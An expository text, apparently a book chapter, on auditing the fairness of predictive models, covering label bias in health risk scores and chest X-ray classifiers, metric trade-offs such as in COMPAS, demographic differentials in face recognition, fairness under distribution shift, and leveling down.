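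Label bias has many sources. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, list a poor scanner in an underfunded clinic, an inexperienced radiologist at a hospital that mainly serves one community, and software that extracts diagnoses less accurately from reports in some languages. Researchers also often count untested people as healthy, which hides illness in any group that doctors test less. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) proposes a training method for this problem. Death, the outcome life2vec predicts, is less prone to label bias than most outcomes because national registers miss few deaths.

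### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

The best-known case of label bias comes from American care management programs, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and doctors. Health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for these programs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for its program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

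The makers of the score wanted to find people with complex health needs, but they trained the model to predict medical costs. The model used a year of insurance claims to predict the next year's costs, and it did not use race.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

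The score came close to satisfying sufficiency for costs but clearly failed to satisfy it for illness. Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score, as well as higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more severe diabetes and anemia.

Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of insurance can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, along with discrimination and lower trust in doctors.

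To estimate the effect on selection, they simulated replacing White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This result doesn't predict what a better model would do, because the simulation used patients' actual numbers of chronic conditions, which no model knows in advance.

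In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's data, each to predict a different outcome. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.0% |
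| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of costs nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, but the selected group accounted for a smaller part of total spending.

Doctors, who made most of the final decisions, did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random among those with similar scores. That difference could easily be chance (reported p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

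Calling the score biased assumes that places in these programs should go to the sickest patients, which is also how the score's makers described their goal. Saving money is one purpose of the programs, and if it were the only one, cost would be the right outcome and the score would have little bias. But the programs work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase some other kinds of spending, such as primary care.

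A count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, so like any other record, it can leave out conditions that doctors missed. If doctors miss more conditions in Black patients, the real difference in illness is larger than the study found. The laboratory results partly protect against this problem, but only for patients who had the tests.

### What researchers have found since

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, repeated the analysis on artificial data that the original team had released, made to match the hospital's records. They trained one model to predict costs without using race. At the 55th percentile of its scores, White patients had higher costs than Black patients. An auditor who looked only at costs might conclude that the scores were too low for White patients and add race to the model to correct this.

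Adding race equalized the costs, so the change looked successful by that measure, but it widened the gap in chronic conditions and made the allocation of care less fair. The model could now predict lower costs for Black patients than for White patients with similar records, so it lowered Black patients' scores.

Reporting standards have also changed. The TRIPOD+AI item on consistent outcome assessment should prompt authors to look for uneven diagnosis. But cost was measured consistently, so a developer could satisfy the item and still miss this problem.

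### The dispute over chest X-rays

Researchers studying the cost score knew which outcome the model predicted and had a separate measure of illness. Chest X-rays are harder to study because the diagnosis itself is in doubt. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three large American collections totaling 707,626 images. Each image is labeled with the diseases present, or "no finding" if there are none. Using one threshold for everyone, the researchers measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model classified as healthy.

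Only the collection from a Boston hospital included race and insurance. There, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had even higher rates. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The smallest combined groups did not consistently have the highest rates, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

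The pattern differed in a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where men and people over 80 had the highest rates. The NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses its researchers are studying, and few of those patients were over 80.

Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis, meaning that the models called fewer of their healthy patients ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that purely random errors would have raised both rates, so the models must be selectively calling these patients healthy. But when disease is less common in some groups, accurate scores with a shared threshold can produce the same pattern, as in the earlier hospital readmission example.

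Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) made this objection in a published reply, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*. In the Stanford collection, 7% to 9% of women over 40 were labeled "no finding", depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. We would expect a single threshold to give different error rates for groups that differ this much. If that is the cause, developers can reweight the training data or adjust the thresholds, but if doctors have mislabeled some groups more than others, relabeling the images is the most effective remedy.

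They also object to the test data, because the original team split each collection at random, which left the same kinds of label errors in the training and test images. As in the example with two groups, a model that had learned to underdiagnose could appear fair, and a correct model could appear biased. If the test labels are accurate enough to prove underdiagnosis, then the training labels are accurate too, and the model can't have learned the bias from them.

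This is a good reason to doubt that the study identified a cause, but biased test labels can't by themselves make a correct model appear to underdiagnose. If radiologists miss more disease in Black patients, a correct model would find disease that the labels omit, so it would appear to *over*diagnose Black patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found apparent underdiagnosis instead.

Two other explanations fit better: disease may be rarer in some groups, or the labels may make it look rarer than it is. Either would lead a model to classify more people in those groups as healthy, and we can't tell from the labels alone which is right. The mix of diseases may also matter, since the patients the model wrongly classified as healthy were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have fluid around the lungs.

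*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) was a second critical comment. According to *Diagnosis* (Lee, 2022), a news report on the exchange, the original team agreed with several points about differences in prevalence, training on biased data and automatic labeling, and maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before doctors use such models. Bernhardt and colleagues did not claim that the models were fair.

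### Later evidence on the X-ray labels

Software had assigned the labels in the Boston collection by reading radiologists' reports. To test those labels, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), who included two members of the original team, had a radiologist reread 1,200 reports labeled "no finding" for *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*. Only 64.1% of those labels were correct. The labels' accuracy didn't differ significantly by sex, ethnicity or the combination of the two, but it was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40.

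Their own models also underdiagnosed Black patients more than White patients at a fixed threshold, but AUROC and calibration error did not differ significantly between the two groups. This supports the view that the racial gap comes largely from applying one threshold to groups with different rates of recorded disease, though it doesn't show that the recorded rates are right.

Age is different because AUROC was much lower for older patients. Zhang and colleagues suggest that poor labels may be partly responsible. But the 64.1% is a precision, so it depends on the share of patients who are healthy. Suppose the software gives the label "no finding" to 90% of healthy patients and, wrongly, to 10% of ill ones. The label would be right 86% of the time in a group where 40% of patients are healthy, but 61% of the time in a group where 15% are. Older patients could therefore have less reliable "no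 finding" labels even if the software read their reports as well as it read younger patients' reports.

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) examined disagreement among eight radiologists who had assessed 500 patients from the Stanford collection. No group had disproportionately more disagreement, and the paper concludes that label errors are probably not a major cause of the gaps. This conclusion is too strong, because radiologists who agree can all be wrong in the same way. Their disagreements also reveal little about errors by the software that labeled the training images.

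*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found similar gaps in a newer model that learns from both images and text. In the Boston data, underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points. Groups with more underdiagnosis again had less overdiagnosis, so this result has the same possible explanations as the 2021 study's result.

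Work on reducing the gaps still relies on the disputed kind of label. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026), for example, uses the NIH collection's original 15 labels. A method that equalizes errors against these labels might not equalize errors in real diagnoses. Testing it on other public collections doesn't show whether it does, because their patients also differ. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that most patients in the PadChest collection are over 65, while patients aged 40 to 65 dominate the Stanford and NIH collections.

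It is also hard to tell how common label bias is across medicine. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, classified 19% of the instances of bias it found as label or annotation bias and 38% as problems of data representation. These percentages are based on what researchers reported and don't show what caused the gaps. According to *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), researchers often acknowledge that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias.

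### Adding label bias on purpose

Stanley and colleagues avoided the uncertainty about real labels by creating the errors themselves. They trained models to identify dense breast tissue in about 192,000 mammograms, grouped by scanner manufacturer. In one group at a time, they changed the labels of 30% of the patients in the second-highest density category from "dense" to "not dense". They then scored the models against the original labels.

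The effect depended on whether the labels used to set the threshold were also wrong. The researchers chose a threshold that flagged 10% of the images labeled "not dense" in a validation set, a separate part of the data. The table shows the true positive rate in the group with the altered labels.

| Group with altered labels | Share of images | No altered labels | Altered in training only | Altered in training and validation |
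|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| A random third of all images | 33.3% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |

Arithmetic explains most of the collapse for Hologic. After the change, about a fifth of the images labeled "not dense" actually show dense tissue, so a threshold that flags only 10% of all images with that label can flag at most about half of the mislabeled ones. The model still ranked the images well, since its true positive rate was 0.898 with a threshold set from the correct labels.

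The random third shows that label bias can do harm without creating a gap. The model could not distinguish that group's images from the rest, so the wrong labels affected its predictions for everyone, and the true positive rate fell to about 0.83 in all three thirds. With Fujifilm and GE, whose images the model could distinguish, most of the harm stayed within the affected group.

This matters for demographic groups because models can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray almost perfectly, whereas sex can be harder to identify from retinal photographs. But Stanley and colleagues tested only scanner groups and one error rate, and they had to assume that the original labels were correct.

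### Checking against an independent measure

The most direct way to detect label bias is to compare the scores with a second measure of the outcome that doesn't have the same errors. Obermeyer and colleagues did this with chronic conditions and laboratory results. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals and can reveal a problem even when the original breakdown looks perfect.

Checking labels against a second measure works only if that measure is unbiased. Zhang and colleagues checked their X-ray model against deaths in hospital and length of stay. Among patients with the same predicted chance of "no finding", the share with long stays differed considerably by age. This could mean the labels are worse for some ages, but older people may also stay longer for reasons unrelated to their lungs. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right.

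### Relabeling a sample

When no second measure exists, experts can check a sample of the labels to find out how often they are wrong in each group. The checked sample can also serve as a clean test set. In the mammogram experiment, correct validation labels alone would have prevented most of the harm to the Hologic group.

The check can find only errors that the experts can see. Zhang and colleagues' radiologist read the reports but not the X-rays, so the check could find mistakes by the software but not disease that the original radiologist had missed. It also covered only reports labeled "no finding", so it couldn't show how often the software had reported disease that wasn't there.

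The radiologist also read only roughly 200 reports for each combination of sex and ethnicity. With accuracy near 64%, two such groups would have to differ by about 9 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Smaller differences in label quality could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Making assumptions explicit

Checking against a second measure requires an assumption about how that measure relates to the truth. Mhasawade and colleagues describe two such assumptions. If illness produces the record, as with a diagnosis, the record is unbiased when equally ill people are equally likely to have it in every group. The opening example doesn't meet this condition, because the probability that an ill person has the record is 90% in one group and 60% in the other. If the measure comes before the outcome, as high blood pressure comes before a stroke, people with the same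 measurement must have the same risk of the outcome in every group.

If a score violates sufficiency when tested against an unbiased record of illness, it also violates sufficiency for the illness itself. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a noisy record can hide a real difference. In a simulation with two unbiased records, the violation looked smaller with the noisier one. For a measure that comes before the outcome, a pass is conclusive, but drawing a conclusion from a failure requires further assumptions.

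The method requires at least one unbiased measure, but a measure's lack of bias can't be proven from the data. Mhasawade and colleagues assume that chronic conditions are an unbiased sign of health, although uneven diagnosis could make that false. They leave open how to detect label bias without such a measure.

An analyst without an unbiased measure can still ask how bad the errors would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose a model finds 80% of the recorded cases in both groups of the opening example. If nobody has a false diagnosis, the true positive rate for all ill people is:

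share of cases recorded × 0.80 + share not recorded × share of unrecorded cases found

The share of unrecorded cases that the model finds is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1. The real true positive rate is therefore between 0.72 and 0.82 in group 1, and between 0.48 and 0.88 in group 2. The equal scores are compatible with a gap of up to 0.34 against group 2 or 0.16 in its favor. There is no gap if the model finds unrecorded cases as often as recorded ones, but this assumption is doubtful when the people with missing diagnoses also have less information in their records.

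*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) develops this kind of sensitivity analysis for several sources of bias, including a mismatch between the recorded outcome and the one that matters. The resulting ranges reflect uncertainty but can be too wide to support a decision, and an analyst still needs a plausible limit on how many cases the records miss.

Stronger assumptions can give more precise answers. *Detecting clinician implicit biases in diagnoses using proximal causal inference* uses UK Biobank data to estimate how much a patient's social or demographic characteristics affect a doctor's diagnosis through particular pathways. These estimates depend on a causal model of how the diagnosis came about. *Fairness On The Ground* warns that causal methods for label bias are very sensitive to the model's structure, which researchers usually can't verify from data.

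## When a gap shows unfairness and when equal scores show robustness

Even when the recorded outcomes are right in every group, an analyst still has to decide what to conclude from a breakdown. Many people argue from a gap to unfairness:

1. The model is less accurate for one group than for others.
2. The difference is real, and not a product of chance or faulty data.
3. The difference harms the group.
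4. Someone could have avoided it.
5. Therefore the model is unfair to the group.

Others argue from equal scores to fairness and robustness:

1. The model scores equally well for every group.
2. Therefore it is fair.
3. Therefore it will also hold up for every group in other places.

The argument that a performance gap between groups shows unfairness is good when all its premises are true, though it leaves out whether avoiding the gap would have done more harm to someone else. The argument that equal scores show robustness is much weaker, because a model with equal scores can still be unfair, fragile or both.

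### Less accurate by which measure?

A model can be less accurate for a group by one measure and equally accurate by another, and sometimes it has to be. Rearranging the earlier formula that links precision to the base rate π gives a group's false positive rate:

FPR = π / (1 − π) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

Suppose precision and the true positive rate are both 0.6 in two groups, but the base rate is 50% in the first and 30% in the second. The false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.40 in the first group and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.17 in the second. People without the outcome are therefore more than twice as likely to get a false alarm in the first group. Retraining cannot remove this difference while precision and the true positive rate stay equal across the groups, unless the model stops making false alarms.

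This identity explains the dispute over COMPAS, the commercial risk score used in Broward County. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which compared the scores with later arrest records. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its ratings indicated the same risk of reoffending for both groups. In ProPublica's data, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants rated medium or high risk reoffended.

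Both sides' figures were correct. About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants reoffended, and the true positive rates were 0.72 and 0.52 respectively. With these numbers, the identity gives false positive rates of 0.44 and 0.23, almost exactly what ProPublica found. If White defendants had had the same precision and true positive rate as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been 0.27. So the difference in base rates alone would produce most of the gap.

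Alexandra Chouldechova published the identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). The core of their proof is short. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome, and y the average score of people without it:

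πx + (1 − π)y = π, so y = π / (1 − π) × (1 − x)

If two groups have different base rates but the same x, then y must differ between them unless prediction is perfect (x = 1).

These results confirm that a higher false positive rate is only weak evidence of unfairness when base rates differ. They don't show that COMPAS is fair, because the base rates come from arrests, which may be subject to label bias, and a model can have similar precision across groups while ignoring useful information about one of them. Someone who says a model is "less accurate" for a group has to say which errors they mean and why those errors matter most.

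In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) tried to measure how much fairness measures conflict in face recognition. Alsayed ran two models, FaceNet and ArcFace, on a public set of photographs and compared accuracy, false positives and false negatives in four groups. The differences were combined into an index, where 0 means the measures agree completely. The index was 1.10 to 1.14 for FaceNet and 0.99 to 1.05 for ArcFace, and Alsayed interprets values above 1 as substantial disagreement.

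There are good reasons to doubt this. The photographs had no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names. All three measures in the published table also rank the four groups in the same order. The index may be counting this agreement as disagreement, because high accuracy is good and a high error rate is bad, but the published formula doesn't reverse either one. The formula gives about 0.91 for the table as published and 0.02 with accuracy reversed. The table is also inconsistent, because the best group's error rates of 5% and 3% imply an accuracy between 95% and 97%, but its listed accuracy is only 90%.

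The general point does not depend on this study. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports that research by the testing company Fime and academic partners also found no single measure reliable for assessing demographic bias. A British police test, described below, is a clear real-world example.

### Why a gap in face recognition is stronger evidence

Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) points out that this task has an objectively correct answer, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Even a perfect model of early death would miss many deaths, and would miss more in some groups than in others. But two clear photographs of different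 people usually contain enough information to tell them apart, so a false match is much more likely than a missed death to result from a flaw in the software. Differences in the spread of risk, which explain many gaps in health prediction, don't arise in the same way in face recognition.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that companies submit. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (updated December 2025) describes a test in which each algorithm searches for a face among about 728,000 border photographs of 350,000 people. NIST divides people by sex and by four regions of birth, which stand in for ethnicity. A false positive occurs when a search for someone who isn't in the collection returns a match above the threshold.

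NIST highlights results in which East Asian women had about 200 times as many false positives as East European women, and West African women about 19 times as many. For another algorithm, the rate was never more than three times that of East European women.

Part of these differences comes from group sizes in the collection, which contained 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 East European women. Each additional person is another chance for a false match. If false positives rise in proportion to the size of a person's own group, correcting for group size lowers the ratio for East Asian women from 200 to about 60. The same correction raises the ratio for West African women, of whom there were only 10,675, from 19 to about 50. Proportionality is only a rough assumption, but group size clearly can't explain most of the difference.

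According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, false positives and false negatives tend to have different causes. False negatives depend heavily on image quality. For example, poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera that staff don't adjust for very tall or short people photographs them at an angle. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, when an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of people from one group, which can happen if the training data has too few images of that group. A gap in false positives is therefore better evidence of a fault in the algorithm than a gap in false negatives, which may come from the photography.

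The Federation of American Scientists reports that the top algorithm in March 2025 had a false match rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65 (about one in 50 comparisons) as for East European men aged 35 to 50 (about one in 15,000). This is the most extreme pair among many small groups, so chance probably exaggerates the gap. Averages over broader groups are more reliable. Across the ten best algorithms, the false match rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for East Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35.

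Even when a question has a correct answer, the data can record it wrongly. If a visa office files a photograph under the wrong name, a correct match will look like a false one, and these mistakes may be more common in some countries. Cameras also differ between countries. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the federation that racial gaps in practice are closer to a factor of 1.5, though he has an obvious interest in reporting small gaps. Mislabeled photographs could plausibly inflate the ratios, but they would affect every algorithm tested on the same photographs, so they can't explain why some algorithms have much smaller gaps than others.

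In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that different algorithms had taken the lead in NIST's one-to-one tests, but the demographic gaps remained. NIST calls such a gap a "demographic differential" because "bias" has too many meanings.

### The test of British police face search

British police can search the Police National Database for the face of an unknown person, such as someone filmed at a crime scene. The software lists the most similar faces, which officers then review. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software (Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5) for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

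The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and about 180,000 police custody photographs. The custody photographs were divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. In 3,513 searches the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, and in 3,914 it did not.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Scores on this measure would be practically equal for every group. The table shows the results with a threshold, in percent.

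| Group | Correct matches, threshold 0.9 | Correct matches, threshold 0.8 | False positives, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.9 | 99.0 | 2.7 |
| Asian | 97.9 | 99.4 | 4.0 |
| Black | 86.9 | 99.2 | 5.5 |
| White | 91.3 | 98.7 | 0.04 |
| Black women | 90.1 | 99.4 | 9.9 |
| Black men | 83.0 | 98.9 | 0.4 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the software found people from all three ethnic groups about equally often, but it produced false positives for Black people more than 100 times as often as for White people. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but there was a gap of 11 points in correct matches between the groups. Asian people had the most correct matches at 0.9, but at 0.8 they had a hundred times as many false positives as White people. So whether the software favors Asian people or White people depends on the measure.

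Chance doesn't explain the false positives. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, but even the low end of the 95% interval for their false positive rate is about 5%.

A false positive puts someone in the database at risk, because police might wrongly treat them as a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the submitted photograph. False candidates usually belong to the same group as the person police are looking for, so each group's share of them depends on whom police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated this effect by weighting the searches to match arrest figures, with a threshold of 0.7. Black women's share of the false top candidates fell from 37% to 9%, and White men's rose from 4% to 29%. The laboratory concludes that the mix of searches can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias.

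But this comparison understates the algorithm's contribution. In the same arrest figures, Black women are 1% of the people arrested and White men are 69%. Black women's share of false candidates is therefore nine times their share of arrests, while White men's is less than half of theirs.

The laboratory considers a system equitable if groups don't differ, if the difference isn't statistically significant, or if it has no consequences for the people concerned. The significance criterion is too lenient. At a threshold of 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White people, but the laboratory judged the difference too small to be significant. That is partly because the test included only 60 Black women, and a larger test might well have shown a real difference at the same threshold.

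It is less clear how much harm the gap has done. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said there was no evidence of adverse impact in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine wrongful arrests linked to mistaken face matches by March 2026, mostly of Black people. In some cases, police relied on very poor images or ignored contrary evidence, so the software was only part of the cause.

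### Could someone have avoided the gap?

A gap is avoidable if a different model, more data, a different threshold or a decision not to use the model would have prevented it. The best evidence is usually an alternative that does better on the same test. In NIST's results, one company kept the gap in false positives within a factor of three, so a gap of a factor of 200 is avoidable. The Federation of American Scientists found that some leading developers had greatly reduced their gaps since 2018, while others had made no progress or got worse. Large improvements also followed the *Gender Shades* audit.

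In the British case, police could have set the threshold at 0.9. This would have removed the false positives in the test, but the software would have missed 8% of correct matches instead of 1%. It would have missed Black suspects most often, and crime victims would have borne some of the harm from missed matches. A newer product might have avoided this tradeoff. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the tested version dated from 2020 and that Cognitec had updated it several times since. An update might not have closed the gap, but police had a strong reason to test one.

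The case for unfairness is quite strong here because the gap is real, it exposes some groups to a much greater risk of suspicion, and police had ways to reduce it. But the unfairness comes as much from the choice of software and threshold as from the algorithm. With a threshold of 0.9, the same algorithm would have produced no false positives in this test.

Evidence this good is rare for health models. For life2vec, nobody has shown that a different model would predict the deaths of older Danes as well as those of younger ones. Without a better model or better data, a critic can say that the gap exists and may do harm, but not that someone could have avoided it.

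Test procedures can also make an avoidable gap look smaller. Some face recognition researchers set a separate threshold for each group, choosing the one that gives the highest accuracy for that group. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports such figures for comparison with older work but strongly discourages the practice because it makes systems look fairer than they are. NIST explains that real systems use one threshold because they usually can't adjust it to the person in the photograph.

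### Equal scores in one place and unequal scores in another

Scores depend on the people in the test as well as on the model. In the earlier example, the model was less accurate for the group with more complex cases. If men and women have the same mix of simple and complex cases at one hospital but not at another, such a model will score equally for both sexes at the first hospital and unequally at the second.

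In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied two real examples. In the first, they trained a model to predict which intensive care patients at a Boston hospital would stay for more than three days. They trained it on patients in general units, then applied it to 10,442 patients in the hospital's two heart units. The table shows accuracy in percent.

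| Group | General units | Heart units |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| Women | 77.8 | 78.0 |
| Men | 79.2 | 80.7 |
| Aged 45–64 | 78.8 | 83.2 |
| Aged 65 and over | 76.6 | 77.2 |

Overall accuracy held up, but this hid a gap between men and women that grew from about 1 point to 2.7. The gap grew because the model got better for men. It did not get worse for women. The differences in true and false positive rates between the sexes did not change significantly.

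The growth of the sex gap could also be due to chance. The researchers trained the model ten times to measure how much the results varied, but tested every version on the same patients. With only about 1,760 test patients from the general units, the 95% interval for the original gap extends nearly 4 points on each side. The example shows that a gap can change while the overall score stays stable, but it isn't strong evidence that this model became less fair to women.

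The results for age are more worrying. Accuracy in the general units differed by about 7 points between the best and worst age groups. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the predictions to equalize true and false positive rates across ages, which cut the gap to 0.8 points. But when they applied the adjusted model to the heart units in the same hospital, the gap was 11.4 points, compared with 7 for the unadjusted model.

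Their second model identified skin conditions from photographs. They counted it as correct if its top three predictions included the right condition. They trained it on American patients and also tested it on patients in Colombia, and in Australia and New Zealand. The table again shows accuracy in percent.

| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5 | 81.9 | 87.5 |
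| 30–44 | 88.4 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| 45–64 | 88.9 | 74.7 | 68.4 |
| 65 and over | 87.8 | 69.0 | 66.2 |
| Largest gap | 1.1 | 12.9 | 21.3 |

This is a much clearer failure. An audit in the United States would have found almost equal performance across age groups, but the model did far worse for older people in the other two places. Overall accuracy also fell there, so an ordinary check would at least have detected a problem.

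If groups have equal true and false positive rates in one place, they will also have equal rates in another as long as the model's scores for patients with the same outcome in each group have the same distribution in both places. The researchers tested for differences between the American and Colombian patients and found them in age, in how common each condition was among people of the same age and sex, and in the photographs. The Australian and New Zealand patients came from skin cancer clinics and had more cancers. The different mix of conditions doesn't fully explain the change in the age pattern, because the pattern also changed within individual conditions.

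Adding the Australian and New Zealand data made the training set more varied and roughly doubled its size, but the accuracy of the model's first guess still differed by 11.4 points between age groups in Colombia. The researchers recommend collecting data early from the places where doctors will use a model. Developers can then find such gaps before they affect patients, but only in the places they check.

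### Equality, worst-group performance and stability

"Robust" and "fair" can each refer to several properties, and a model can have one without the others. The table shows the accuracy of three made-up models for two groups, both at the hospital that developed the models and at a new hospital.

| Model | Development hospital | New hospital | Gap at development hospital | Worst score anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
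| Model A | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.89 and 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Model C | 0.82 and 0.82 | 0.85 and 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

Model A scores the same for both groups at both hospitals, but those scores are poor. Model C looks best at the development hospital if the aim is equal scores or a high score for the worst-off group, but its predictions fail for one group at the new hospital. Model B has the largest gap between groups at the development hospital, yet it has the highest scores for both groups at the new one.

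Worst-group performance is a model's score for the group on which it does worst. It reflects the idea that a model should be good enough for everyone, and it would correctly rank Model B above Model A. It also leads to a different conclusion about the intensive care model than the sex gap does, because accuracy for women rose from 77.8% to 78.0% while the gap grew. The skin model fails by either measure, because accuracy for its oldest patients fell by 19 points in Colombia.

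A worst-group score, like any group's score, may be low because of chance in a small sample or because the group's outcomes are inherently harder to predict. It also measures only one group, so a model could become much worse for every other group without changing the score.

Stability, unlike the other two, can't be measured in a single dataset. An analyst also needs results from another hospital, another country or a later year, and these are evidence only about the kinds of change that occurred between the datasets.

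### Closing gaps by making someone worse off

A developer can always close a gap by adding errors to the predictions for the better-served group until they are as bad as the other group's. Philosophers call this leveling down. Derek Parfit made it a famous objection to the view that equality is valuable in itself. That view implies that blinding everyone who can see would be in one way good if it made people more equal.

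This has happened in practice. In 2020, Pfohl and colleagues penalized health models for differences between groups, and performance within groups got worse in almost all cases. Some fairness measures also score this as an improvement. Suppose two face recognition systems have the following false match rates per 100,000 comparisons in four groups. The "worst/average" column divides the highest rate by the geometric mean of all four.

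| System | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Worst/best | Worst/average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Second system | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1.7 |

The second system's error rate is eight times as high for two groups and no lower for any group. Yet its worst-to-best ratio is the same, and its worst-to-average ratio is much better. NIST publishes the worst-to-average ratio for every algorithm. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that NIST was aware of this kind of problem and considered how to avoid ranking an algorithm with very low but unequal error rates below one that is less accurate for everyone. The simplest safeguard is to publish each group's error rate next to any summary.

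One reply to the objection is about incentives. If a shop wrongly stops many innocent Black customers and few White ones, stopping more innocent White customers would help nobody directly, but the shop might fix its system sooner if the errors fell on everyone. This argument works only if the people with the power to fix the system feel the harm. It is much less persuasive in medicine, where a missed cancer in one group does not help patients in another.

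A second reply is that some gaps reflect a division of limited resources. If a hospital has 100 places in a program and its model ranks ill men above equally ill women, correcting the ranking will give some of the men's places to women. The men who lose places are worse off, but the leveling-down objection doesn't apply, because it covers only changes that harm one group and benefit no one.

A developer who has closed a gap should report how errors changed in each group. A change that lowered errors in the worse-served group was probably an improvement, but one that closed the gap only by raising errors in the better-served group was not, even if every measure of equality improved.

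### Does harm depend on accuracy or on the decision?

Some critics think accuracy is the wrong thing to debate, since a prediction harms nobody until someone acts on it. If a clinic treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, a patient gets the same treatment decision whether the model predicts 2% or 4%. A model could therefore be much less accurate for one group at such low risks without changing anyone's treatment.

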